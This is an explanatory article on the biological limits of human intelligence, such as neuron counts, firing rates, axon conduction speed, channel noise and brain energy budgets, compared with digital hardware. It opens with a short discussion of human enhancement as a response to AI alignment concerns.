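# Biological limits on human intelligence compared with digital hardware

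## What is being compared, and what counts as a limit?

The human brain and the digital computer both process information with electrical signals, but the brain is made of living cells and the computer of silicon switches. An average brain weighs about 1,400 grams, has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and uses 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper on linking brains to computer networks. Brain cells are limited in how often they can fire and how fast their signals travel, and a person can attend to only a few things at once. Computer hardware has limits too, but most are far higher. Some of the brain's limits would apply to anything built of neurons, while others reflect the conditions in which people's ancestors happened to live.

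### Neurons and their wiring

A neuron is a signalling cell. When it receives enough signals from other neurons close together, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential. The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to branches whose tips form synapses, the contact points with other cells. At most synapses, the spike ends by triggering the release of a chemical, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike.

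Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the cell's membrane that open to let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. A single channel is an unreliable switch because ordinary heat can flip it open or shut, and a change in voltage only alters the odds that it opens, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) explains. Neurons signal reliably because each has many channels, whose errors mostly average out.

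Some axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that makes spikes travel faster. Long-distance axons make up most of the brain's white matter, which gets its colour from myelin. Grey matter holds the cell bodies. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of grey matter, and reasoning, language and planning depend on it.

Nearly every recent paper that gives a number of neurons in the human brain gives 86 billion. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, which had an average of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so few brains, the standard error is about 4 billion and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found used the same method on five elderly women and gave an average of 67 billion,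 with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. The 86 billion figure is still accurate enough for comparisons with hardware, where the differences are often factors of thousands or millions.

About 16 billion of those neurons, or 19 percent, are in the cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. These counts also vary. The three studies the review compares found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had twice as many cortical neurons as others. Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement.

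The number of synapses in the human brain is usually estimated at about 10^14, or a hundred trillion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes the standard method, which is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halve the result because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. A total of 10^14 therefore implies an average of about 2,300 synapses per neuron, including both incoming and outgoing connections.

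### Transistors, clocks and accelerators

A transistor is an electronic switch in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. Scientific American likens transistors to ion channels because both gate electrical signals. If that comparison is right, it is a mistake to compare the number of transistors in a chip with the number of neurons in a brain. A neuron has many channels and thousands of synapses, so it is more like a circuit than a switch. The size of the equivalent circuit is disputed.

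Engineers join transistors into circuits that do logic and arithmetic, and a clock, which is a regular electrical pulse, keeps the circuits in step. At each tick, the circuits take in one set of values and start to work out the next. A clock rate of 2 gigahertz means two billion ticks per second. The brain has no common clock of this kind, so the popular comparison between clock rate and the firing rate of neurons is a little awkward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, compares 2 gigahertz with a neuron's peak of about 200 spikes per second.

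Most advanced AI runs on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs, the best-known type), which are chips that do many arithmetic operations at the same time. They suit AI because the software consists largely of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another's results. Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. AI software also has "neurons", which are numbers that a program calculates, but the word "neuron" always refers to a cell below.

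### Why people ask

Much of the current interest in the brain's limits comes from worry about AI. Aligning AI systems, which means making them behave in ways that people prefer, is difficult partly because the systems are hard to supervise. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues attribute this to the speed and scale at which modern systems act, and to the fact that people cannot easily see how a system arrives at what it does. One conceivable remedy is a more intelligent supervisor.

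Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked on AI alignment for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and concluded that no one alive, including him, is smart enough to solve it. *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes that some of the people born from edited embryos will understand artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) well enough to keep its goals safe.

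*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that people need brainpower to understand AGI before they build it. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Doing harm usually takes less understanding than doing good. For example, it is easier to make a pile of nuclear fuel melt down than to draw steady power from it. With most technologies, people gain the missing understanding by trial and error, but if a badly aligned AGI kills everyone, there is no second trial. tsvibt accepts as valid the worry that many of the new geniuses would build dangerous AI faster. He replies that a society which draws its cleverest people into dangerous work has a problem that itself needs more brainpower to fix. This reply is weak because it would justify more intelligence whatever the extra intelligence did. His better reply is that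 sufficiently able researchers would recognise the danger and stop, but he supports it with intuition and analogy, and very capable people already disagree about the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also favour enhancement. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes researchers "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, who might reliably notice when they were fooling themselves. Governments would first have to halt the development of advanced AI to give these researchers years or decades to work. Another page on the site, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, answers "No" to whether enhancement could let people compete with AI if its development were not halted. It compares the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race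 the Model T, which may be possible in principle but would not have been ready by the time the cars arrived.

Mint's *From Musk to Meta* reports that Elon Musk presents the brain implants of his company Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent machines. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, gives the main reason for doubt in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He thinks large-scale enhancement before AGI could help with alignment, but would not let people keep up for more than a few weeks or months after AGI arrived, because research would go on improving the AI while brains stayed much the same.

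These hopes require very different gains in human intelligence. Keeping pace with machines that keep improving requires gains that are fast and have no ceiling. Solving alignment during a halt might require only a single finite gain, which would be possible even with a ceiling somewhat above Einstein's intelligence. So the finding that biology imposes limits settles little until we know where those limits are.

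### What an IQ score measures

People who want to put a number on "above Einstein" usually use IQ. To make an IQ test, psychologists give a set of mental tasks to a large representative sample, called the norm sample. They set the average score at 100 and scale the scores so that one standard deviation (SD) equals 15 points. About two thirds of people then score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130.

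These scores are of interest because, as Charles Spearman discovered in 1904, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on every other kind. The general factor, *g*, is the statistical summary of that pattern. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results and found a general component in every one, typically accounting for around 40 percent of the differences between people. They also stress that nobody knows what produces it. It could be a single property of the brain or the combined effect of many, and the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed long ago that the pattern could arise with no general factor underneath. Because no one knows what physical quantity *g* tracks, no one can calculate how many IQ points an enhancement such as faster axons or extra neurons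 would add.

An IQ score also differs from a weight or a length in that it places a person relative to other people. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Yet Haier calls the scale an interval scale, on which equal gaps in score should represent equal differences in intelligence. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* fits his example better because it treats the scores as at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people but don't define the distances between them.

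At the top of the range, IQ scores can't even rank people. The WAIS-IV, a widely used adult test, stops at 160, four standard deviations above the average, and everyone at or beyond that level gets the same score. Its makers normed it on 2,200 people. RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, calculates that only about one person in 31,574 reaches 160 on a bell curve, so the expected number of such people in the norm sample is 0.07. The meaning of 160 therefore already depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Russell Warne, the company's chief scientist, says a score of 165 is beyond the standard scale of every major clinical test.

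*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt), proposes creating many people seven SDs above the average. That is an IQ of 205, which the bell curve predicts for about one person in a trillion, and only about eight billion people are alive. No test could rank such a person, and there is no one to rank them against. The number can still serve as shorthand for a genetic calculation that adds up the effects of DNA variants associated with higher scores among ordinary people. The calculation assumes that the total keeps rising in a straight line far outside the range where anyone has checked. Whether it does depends on how brains work and can't be determined from the IQ scale.

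Spikes per second, metres per second and watts have a true zero and equal steps, so it makes sense to call one signal a thousand times faster than another. These measures are better for finding limits, although relating them to intelligence remains hard.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits come from physics and apply to any device, whatever it is made of. For example, no signal in a brain or a chip can travel faster than light, about 300 million metres per second. The fastest axons carry spikes at about 120 metres per second, over two million times slower.

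A limit of neural tissue follows from how neurons work and would hold for any brain made of them. For example, thinner axons would let neurons pack more closely and exchange signals sooner, but a thinner axon has fewer ion channels, so their random errors average out less. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated in 2005 and 2007 that at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a single channel opening by accident can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes every second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Scientific American attributes this limit to the laws of physics, and heat does cause the random openings, but the diameter at which they set off false spikes depends on the ion channel. When the article appeared in 2011, the latest chips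 had transistors of 22 nanometres. The article estimated that noise would cause problems for transistors too, at around 10 nanometres, but engineers could start again with a different design.

A limit of circumstance comes from the conditions in which human ancestors lived, and modern conditions or medicine may remove it. Scarce food is the standard example. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories burned at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. For people who often went hungry, a brain that needed still more could have been fatal. tsvibt argues that using more calories is hardly a disadvantage for people with a reliable food supply. That seems right as far as food goes, but the energy a brain uses becomes heat, which the body has to carry away. How well it can do so depends on tissue and blood flow, which a better food supply doesn't change, so removing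 the limit on food can expose a limit on cooling.

How far enhancement could go therefore depends on which kind of limit the brain reaches first. If only circumstance holds the brain back, better nutrition, surgery or genetic changes within the normal human design might bring real gains. If the limit comes from neural tissue itself, no drug or edited gene will overcome it while the brain still consists of neurons, and the only remaining option is to connect the brain to something else. A limit set by physics would apply to machines as well.

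Few of these limits are absolute, though. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead. According to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its spikes by only about 40 percent. Well-fed people could supply more energy for thicker axons than their ancestors could, but at some point the thicker axons would push the rest of the brain apart and lengthen the distances that spikes have to cross.

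## How fast can neurons fire and pass signals on?

Two delays limit how quickly one neuron can act on another. A neuron needs time to recover after each spike, and the spike takes time to reach the next cell and affect it.

### What happens during a spike

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Pumps in the membrane keep sodium concentrated outside the cell and potassium concentrated inside. When signals from other neurons raise the voltage to a threshold, enough sodium channels open that the inflow of positively charged sodium raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. This feedback makes the inside positive within a fraction of a millisecond. The sodium channels then block themselves, slower potassium channels open, and potassium flows out until the inside is negative again.

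The blocked sodium channels can't reopen until the voltage has fallen and they have had time to recover. For roughly a millisecond, called the absolute refractory period, no stimulus, however strong, can trigger another spike. This limits a neuron to about 1,000 spikes per second, or 1,000 hertz (Hz). For a few milliseconds after that period, only an unusually strong stimulus can trigger a spike, so most neurons fire well below this limit.

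A few kinds of neuron can fire at close to 1,000 Hz. Van Beugen, Gao and colleagues (2013) recorded bursts of tens of spikes at over 800 Hz from granule cells, which are small neurons in the cerebellum, in awake rabbits and mice (*High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission*). The axons that feed those cells can reach 1,000 Hz, according to *Bassoon Speeds Vesicle Reloading at a Central Excitatory Synapse*. At such rates, the synapse must quickly restock the chemical it releases. Without the protein Bassoon, these synapses reload at little more than half the normal rate.

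Cortical neurons are slower. *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) tested 92 of the fastest cells in tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy. Each cell received increasing current in half-second steps until its spikes became too small to count. The maximum rate averaged 338 Hz over the half second and 453 Hz when calculated from the gap between the two closest spikes. Cells with briefer spikes reached higher rates.

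These fast-spiking cells inhibit their neighbours. Pyramidal neurons, the cortex's main excitatory cells, send most of its long-distance signals and can't fire as fast. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that human pyramidal neurons followed electrical pulses reliably at 20 Hz, but at 50 or 100 Hz their firing soon dropped to about the rate that 20 Hz pulses produced. So Bostrom's peak of 200 Hz is too low for the fastest cells and probably more than most pyramidal neurons can sustain.

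Average rates are much lower still, at a few hertz or less across the cortex, largely because spikes use energy. Few neurons fire close to that average. Firing rates among the cortex's principal cells span at least four orders of magnitude (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013, *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*), and at any time a small minority of cells is much more active than the rest. Raising the peak rate would therefore do little for most neurons, which almost never reach their current peak.

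### The time for one step

When a spike arrives at a synapse, calcium enters the tip of the axon and makes it release a chemical, which crosses a tiny gap and opens channels in the receiving cell. This takes about half a millisecond to a millisecond. The receiving cell's voltage usually takes longer to climb to the threshold, because the membrane stores charge and so its voltage can't change suddenly. The membrane time constant measures this delay as the time the voltage needs to cover about 63 percent of the distance to a new level after a steady current begins. It averaged 10 milliseconds in the human cells that Wang and colleagues recorded.

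A neuron that receives strong input can reach its threshold well before one time constant has passed. One step, from a spike in one neuron to a spike in a nearby one, takes roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds. Signals from more distant regions take longer to arrive.

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this figure in what became known as the 100-step argument. People can recognise something and respond to it in about half a second. For example, 30-year-olds in a Scottish study took an average of 539 milliseconds to see which of four digits had appeared and press the matching button (Der and Deary, 2017, *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*). That is enough time for about 54 steps of 10 milliseconds each, or 108 steps of 5 milliseconds. Any procedure the brain follows must therefore finish within about a hundred sequential steps.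 A conventional computer program for recognising objects would have needed millions, so the brain must do a lot of work in parallel at each step.

The argument limits how many steps can happen in sequence, but not the total amount of work, since billions of neurons can take part in each step. It also applies only to quick responses. Someone who thinks about a problem for ten minutes has time for 60,000 steps or more.

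A neuron that fires at 5 Hz produces one spike every 200 milliseconds on average, so it has only about a 5 percent chance of spiking during any 10-millisecond step. That step is too short for the next cell to estimate the neuron's firing rate. In fast recognition, at least, cells must respond to whichever inputs happen to spike at about the same moment, so the timing of the spikes' arrival matters.

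### Speed along the axon

A spike moves because sodium entering at one point drives current along the inside of the axon. The current raises the voltage of the membrane ahead, which opens sodium channels there, and the process repeats. The spike's speed depends on how far ahead the current reaches before it leaks away or gets used up charging the membrane.

Doubling an axon's diameter quadruples the cross-section that current can flow through but also doubles the membrane it must charge, so the net advantage is a factor of two. Current leaks out as it spreads along the axon, and its reach grows only with the square root of that advantage. This reach, called the length constant, is λ = √(d·Rm / 4Ri), where d is the diameter, Rm the resistance of a patch of membrane and Ri the resistance of the fluid inside. The time the membrane takes to charge doesn't depend on d. Speed is roughly reach divided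 by charging time, so in a bare axon it grows with the square root of diameter. Doubling the axon's width therefore makes its spikes only about 40 percent faster, as Balasubramanian says.

Myelin makes a spike's speed roughly proportional to the axon's diameter. The sheath insulates the axon except at small gaps called nodes, and only the nodes have to produce the spike afresh. Wider axons have proportionally thicker sheaths and more widely spaced nodes, so doubling the diameter doubles the distance between nodes. The resistance of the core between one node and the next halves, because it falls to a quarter per millimetre over twice as many millimetres. The charge that the sheath stores over the same stretch doubles. These two changes cancel out, so the spike covers twice the distance in about the same time. A common rule of thumb is 6 metres per second for each micrometre (thousandth of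 a millimetre) of outer diameter.

The human brain is about 15 centimetres from front to back. A spike crosses that distance in 150 milliseconds at 1 metre per second, 15 milliseconds at 10 metres per second and 1.5 milliseconds at 100 metres per second. At the slowest speed, the crossing would take up more than a quarter of the half second needed for a four-choice response. Going from 10 to 100 metres per second saves only 13.5 milliseconds and, by the rule of thumb, requires an axon about 17 micrometres wide, with a hundred times the cross-section of the slower one.

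| To double the speed of | Diameter must grow | Cross-section must grow |
|---|---|---|
| a bare axon | 4 times | 16 times |
| a myelinated axon | 2 times | 4 times |

Thin bare axons in the cortex carry spikes at about 0.2 metres per second, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. If such an axon is 0.3 micrometres wide, the square-root rule implies that it would have to be nearly 190 micrometres wide, thicker than most human hairs, to reach 5 metres per second. A myelinated axon less than one micrometre wide can reach that speed. Because an axon's volume over a fixed distance is proportional to its cross-section, a brain with fast long-distance connections and no myelin would be impossibly large.

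In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (2023), van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues measured these speeds in 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of the brain. They sent a brief pulse into one area and timed the response in another. Speeds along the long connections rose from about 1.5–3 metres per second in children to 3–6 in adults, and delays kept shrinking until at least age 30. The delays include the time the receiving neurons take to respond, so signals must travel along the axons somewhat faster than these figures.

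*Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, another study of surgical patients, avoids that problem by estimating speed from how much the delay grows with distance, which excludes any fixed delay at the synapse. Its estimate is 13.2 metres per second, but distance explained less than 5 percent of the variation in delay, so the true figure could be quite different. Either way, typical connections in the human brain are at least roughly ten times slower than the fastest axons in the body, which carry signals at 120 metres per second.

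### How thin an axon can be

Thinner axons would save space, but their thinness is limited by channel noise, the random opening of ion channels, which can set off false spikes. A thin axon has a high electrical resistance, so the current through one open channel changes its voltage more. Using models based on rat and squid axons, Faisal, White and Laughlin (*Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring*, 2005) calculated that the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axon narrows, until communication breaks down at a diameter of 80 to 100 nanometres.

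Many of the brain's axons are already close to that limit. The average diameter is 0.2 micrometres in the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 in the local branches of pyramidal neurons. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) found that fewer than 1 percent of simulated spikes failed to travel the length of such axons. But after 2 millimetres in a 0.2-micrometre axon, the spread in spike timing had risen from 0.38 to about 0.6 milliseconds, and each spike carried about a quarter less information than at the start. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

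These results come from simulations, because it is hard to record from inside an axon this thin. They are fairly robust, though. The same problems appeared with squid channels at 6 °C and rodent channels at 36 °C. When Faisal and Laughlin changed channel density or membrane resistance by half, the axon either stayed noisy or stopped working.

### Brain rhythms keep their pace

Large groups of neurons become more and less excitable together in regular cycles, or rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Buzsáki and colleagues found that most of these rhythms have nearly the same frequency in small and large mammalian brains, even though brain volume varies by a factor of about 17,000 across mammals and signals have farther to go in a large brain. The main exception is theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Theta runs at 6 to 10 Hz in rodents and 1 to 4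 Hz in humans.

In a mouse, the two halves of the brain are 5 to 10 millimetres apart, and a conduction velocity of 5 metres per second is enough to keep them in step. In a human, the distance is 70 to 140 millimetres, so an equally short delay would require about 70 metres per second and a myelinated axon nearly 12 micrometres wide. Most human axons that cross between the hemispheres are narrower than 0.8 micrometres, but the thickest 0.1 percent can exceed 10. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest that these few giant axons keep the timing roughly constant, using far fewer resources than thickening every axon would. They also note that groups of rhythmic cells can sometimes synchronise despite delays, so giant axons may not be the whole explanation.

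The reason brain rhythms keep the same pace across species matters for enhancement. Buzsáki and colleagues think that brains could have had other rhythms but need these particular ones. They point to mammals' breathing rhythms, which neurons also generate and which range from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic species to 100 a minute in mice. This comparison shows that a neural rhythm can slow down, but it is weak evidence that the brain's faster rhythms could speed up, because even 100 breaths a minute is under 2 Hz, far slower than neurons can fire. The faster rhythms may already be about as fast as membranes and synapses allow.

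On either explanation, faster axons alone would bring limited benefit. Signals would arrive sooner, but the receiving cells' membranes would still take 10 milliseconds to respond. The signals might also arrive at the wrong time, since some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons spikes first, provided both spike within a limited time window.

### What faster neurons would take

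Doubling the width of every myelinated axon in the brain would roughly double signal speed, but it would also quadruple the volume of white matter, which makes up more than 40 percent of the human cortex and its connections. The whole would become about 2.2 times as large, and distances would increase by about 30 percent. A signal that took 30 milliseconds at 5 metres per second would then take about 20 milliseconds, instead of the 15 it would take if distances stayed the same. The receiving cell would respond no faster than before. Thickening only a few important axons would add far less volume, but nobody knows which ones to choose.

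More myelin would help mainly where there is too little, as in multiple sclerosis, a disease that destroys it. For a given outer width, a thicker sheath leaves less room for the axon's core, and beyond a certain point this slows the spike. Healthy axons are generally close to the best balance. Many of the cortex's local axons have no myelin, but they are very thin, and myelin would cover the places where they form synapses.

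Heat speeds up ion channels. Nerves in the arm conduct about 4 percent faster for each degree Celsius, so doctors have to allow for temperature when they test them. A permanent fever of 39 °C might therefore speed up signals by 8 percent, but a body temperature of 42 °C is dangerous, and the brain is already difficult to cool.

There seems to be more room for change in the ion channels. In recordings by Wang and colleagues, fast-spiking cells averaged 450 Hz in the association cortex of monkeys and 338 Hz in humans, while cells in the visual cortex of mice reached 415 Hz. Ordinary mammalian cells can evidently fire faster than they do in the human cortex. But monkeys and mice aren't more intelligent than people, so a higher maximum rate in these cells can't be what makes a brain intelligent.

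### Are people with faster brains more intelligent?

People who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Der and Deary tested 2,196 people in and around Glasgow, aged about 30, 50 or 69. One task was to press a button whenever a zero appeared, and the other was the four-choice task, with four digits and four buttons. The correlation between reaction time and test score was between −0.27 and −0.32 for the simple task and between −0.44 and −0.53 for the four-choice task. The correlations are negative because a shorter time goes with a higher score. In 30-year-olds, simple reaction time accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in scores, and four-choice reaction time for about 19 percent. The intelligence test had a ten-minute limit for 65 questions, so quick people had an advantage whatever their reasoning ability.

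Little of this can be due to the speed of the nerves to and from the brain. A signal from the hand reaches the human cortex in about 20 milliseconds, while the standard deviation of simple reaction time among the 30-year-olds was 74 milliseconds. Even if some people's nerves were half as fast as others', the difference would be too small. Speed inside the brain is harder to rule out. Choosing between four buttons presumably takes more steps than responding to a single signal, so slow neurons would delay it more, which would explain why the correlation is stronger. But choosing also demands more attention and control, and *Binet's Error* describes cognitive control as the main rival to processing speed in explaining *g*.

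Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) measured neurons in tissue from patients who had taken an IQ test before brain surgery, and reported the results in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*. Patients with higher scores had pyramidal neurons with longer dendrites, the branches that receive signals (a correlation of 0.51 in 25 patients). The first spike in a series rose equally fast in people with IQs above and below 100. When the cells fired repeatedly, at 20 to 40 Hz, the spikes kept 84 percent of their initial speed in the higher group and 74 percent in the lower. This is the most direct evidence linking neuron speed to intelligence, but it comes from a few dozen people with epilepsy or tumours, most of whom were taking drugs that affect how neurons fire. The study also can't show whether quicker spikes helped these people think or merely came with larger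 cells.

*Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) tested whether mental speed causes higher intelligence or only correlates with it. In a double-blind trial, people received nicotine through the skin to speed up their information processing. They became faster but did no better on an intelligence test. This is evidence against the idea that speed alone limits test performance, though a temporary boost from one drug doesn't rule out that a brain that was faster from childhood would learn more.

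On difficult problems, the relationship can reverse. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* found that people with higher intelligence were faster only on simple tests. When problems took seconds or minutes and had no time limit, they took longer than others to reach correct answers. Computer models of the participants' brains, based on each person's white-matter connections, showed a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. Research problems, including those in AI alignment, are much more like these difficult problems than the simple tests.

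## How much energy can a brain use?

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 17 according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). The brain's share of the body's resting energy is highest in newborns and can still be half in early childhood. This is partly because children have small bodies, but the number of synapses also matters. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that the energy used per synapse stays nearly constant as a brain region develops, even though its synapse density and total energy use change a lot.

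Nearly all this energy comes from glucose. Cells break it down with oxygen to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), the molecule that powers most of the work inside them. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP molecules. The brain stores very little fuel, so it depends on a continuous supply from the blood.

### Where the energy goes

The brain's largest use of energy is pumping ions back across the membranes of neurons. A spike itself uses almost no energy, because sodium and potassium ions flow down their electrochemical gradients. Pumps in the membrane then use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they move out and two potassium ions they bring back in. Synapses add to this work, because the chemical they release opens channels that let more sodium into the receiving cell. Even a silent neuron leaks ions, so its pumps have to run constantly.

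Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated each part of this energy use in rodents and concluded that spikes used the most. Later work cut that share sharply, partly because the original figure relied on the giant axons of squid, where sodium is still flowing in when potassium starts to flow out. The two currents partly cancel, and the pumps must then reverse both. According to the review *Synapses*, the currents overlap much less in vertebrate axons. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, reports that the sodium entering during a spike can be only 25 percent above the theoretical minimum. The early budgets also underestimated the energy synapses use, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests this is likely because they assumed that synapses release their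 chemical less often than they do.

The table compares the 2001 budget, a revised budget that *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* reports for neurons firing at 4 Hz, and the figures Jamadar and colleagues use. Only the last column includes housekeeping, the upkeep of the cell.

| Percentage of grey-matter energy | Attwell and Laughlin | *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* | Jamadar and colleagues |
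|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47 | 22 | 9 |
| Currents at synapses | 34 | about 50 | 49 |
| Resting voltage | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Housekeeping | not included | not included | 11 |

White matter is different. Only 18 percent of its energy goes on signalling, and 58 percent goes on keeping membranes at their resting voltage.

Housekeeping may use more energy than the table shows. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 percent of oxygen use, and making fats for 18 percent. Young brains are still growing, and a slice in a dish receives few signals, so these shares are probably too high for an awake adult.

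### Why so few neurons can be active

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. Measurements of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute and uses about half of them, 1.7 × 10^21, to pump ions. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10^21 of these, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. Lennie estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, including its effects at every synapse it reaches, and that 2.2 × 10^9 of those power the pumps. The energy available for spikes is therefore enough for the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of about nine times per minute each, or 0.16 times per second.

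A neuron sending a strong signal might produce 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz. If the average can't exceed 0.16 Hz, only one neuron in 312 can fire that fast at any moment, and all the others must be silent. Lennie suggests that this is one reason people need selective attention, since the brain has to direct its limited energy to the areas the current task needs.

The figure of 0.16 spikes per second is sensitive to its assumptions because it comes from subtracting one large number from another. If pumping takes 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the average falls to 0.02, and if pumping takes 60 percent, it rises to 0.30. With every doubtful number set to minimize the energy each spike uses, Lennie got 0.94, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. Later work found that axons are more efficient, but even if carrying a spike along the axon and dendrites took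 no energy, the effects at synapses would still limit the average to about 0.27. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes find active cells more easily than silent ones. The exact fraction of neurons that can be highly active at once is uncertain, but it does seem to be small.

Most of this energy moves information around. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) defines computation narrowly, as what a neuron does when it combines its inputs and reaches the threshold for a spike. An earlier version of the paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts for the whole cortex, against 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation and what counts as communication. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex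 uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) gave a ratio of just over 20. Chips have a similar imbalance. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take tens of thousands of times as much energy as adding them.

Levy and Calvert also calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy per bit than the physical ideal. But in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) conclude that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy that physics allows. They simulated small networks and counted the possible firing patterns as information, but the simulation does not show that a real brain can use so many patterns. Their result is too speculative to set against an audit of actual energy use.

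### Information, noise and energy

Laughlin argues that information, noise and energy can't be separated. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, he explains that stiffer ion channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to control. Neurons instead use many loose channels and average out their errors.

Averaging over more channels reduces noise, but the energy required rises quickly. Random error falls with the square root of the number of channels, so halving it takes four times as many channels, and the pumps must return about four times as many ions. With half the noise, a receiving cell can distinguish about twice as many signal levels, a gain of one bit. Each further bit of precision in the same neuron therefore multiplies its signalling energy by about four, whereas two independent neurons can carry twice the information of one for twice the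 energy. A brain therefore uses energy more efficiently if it has many imprecise neurons, and enhancing it by adding ordinary neurons would be more efficient than making its neurons more reliable.

### Thinking hard costs very little

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that compared people at rest with people doing demanding tasks, and found that the tasks raised the brain's energy use by only about 5 percent. That is about 1 watt, or an extra 7 kilocalories over eight hours of concentration. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) notes that the studies estimate energy from glucose use and blood flow, because measuring ATP directly in a human brain is highly invasive. These estimates miss the small part of the brain's ATP that comes from amino acids. But *The restless brain* traces the finding back more than 50 years and gives a similar figure, often below 5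 percent.

Energy use can change much more in a single region than in the brain as a whole. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 percent when people go from darkness to a rich, flickering image. During a task, activity falls in some other regions, which partly offsets the increase. Most of the change comes when a person starts the task, and Jamadar and colleagues found that making the task harder adds little.

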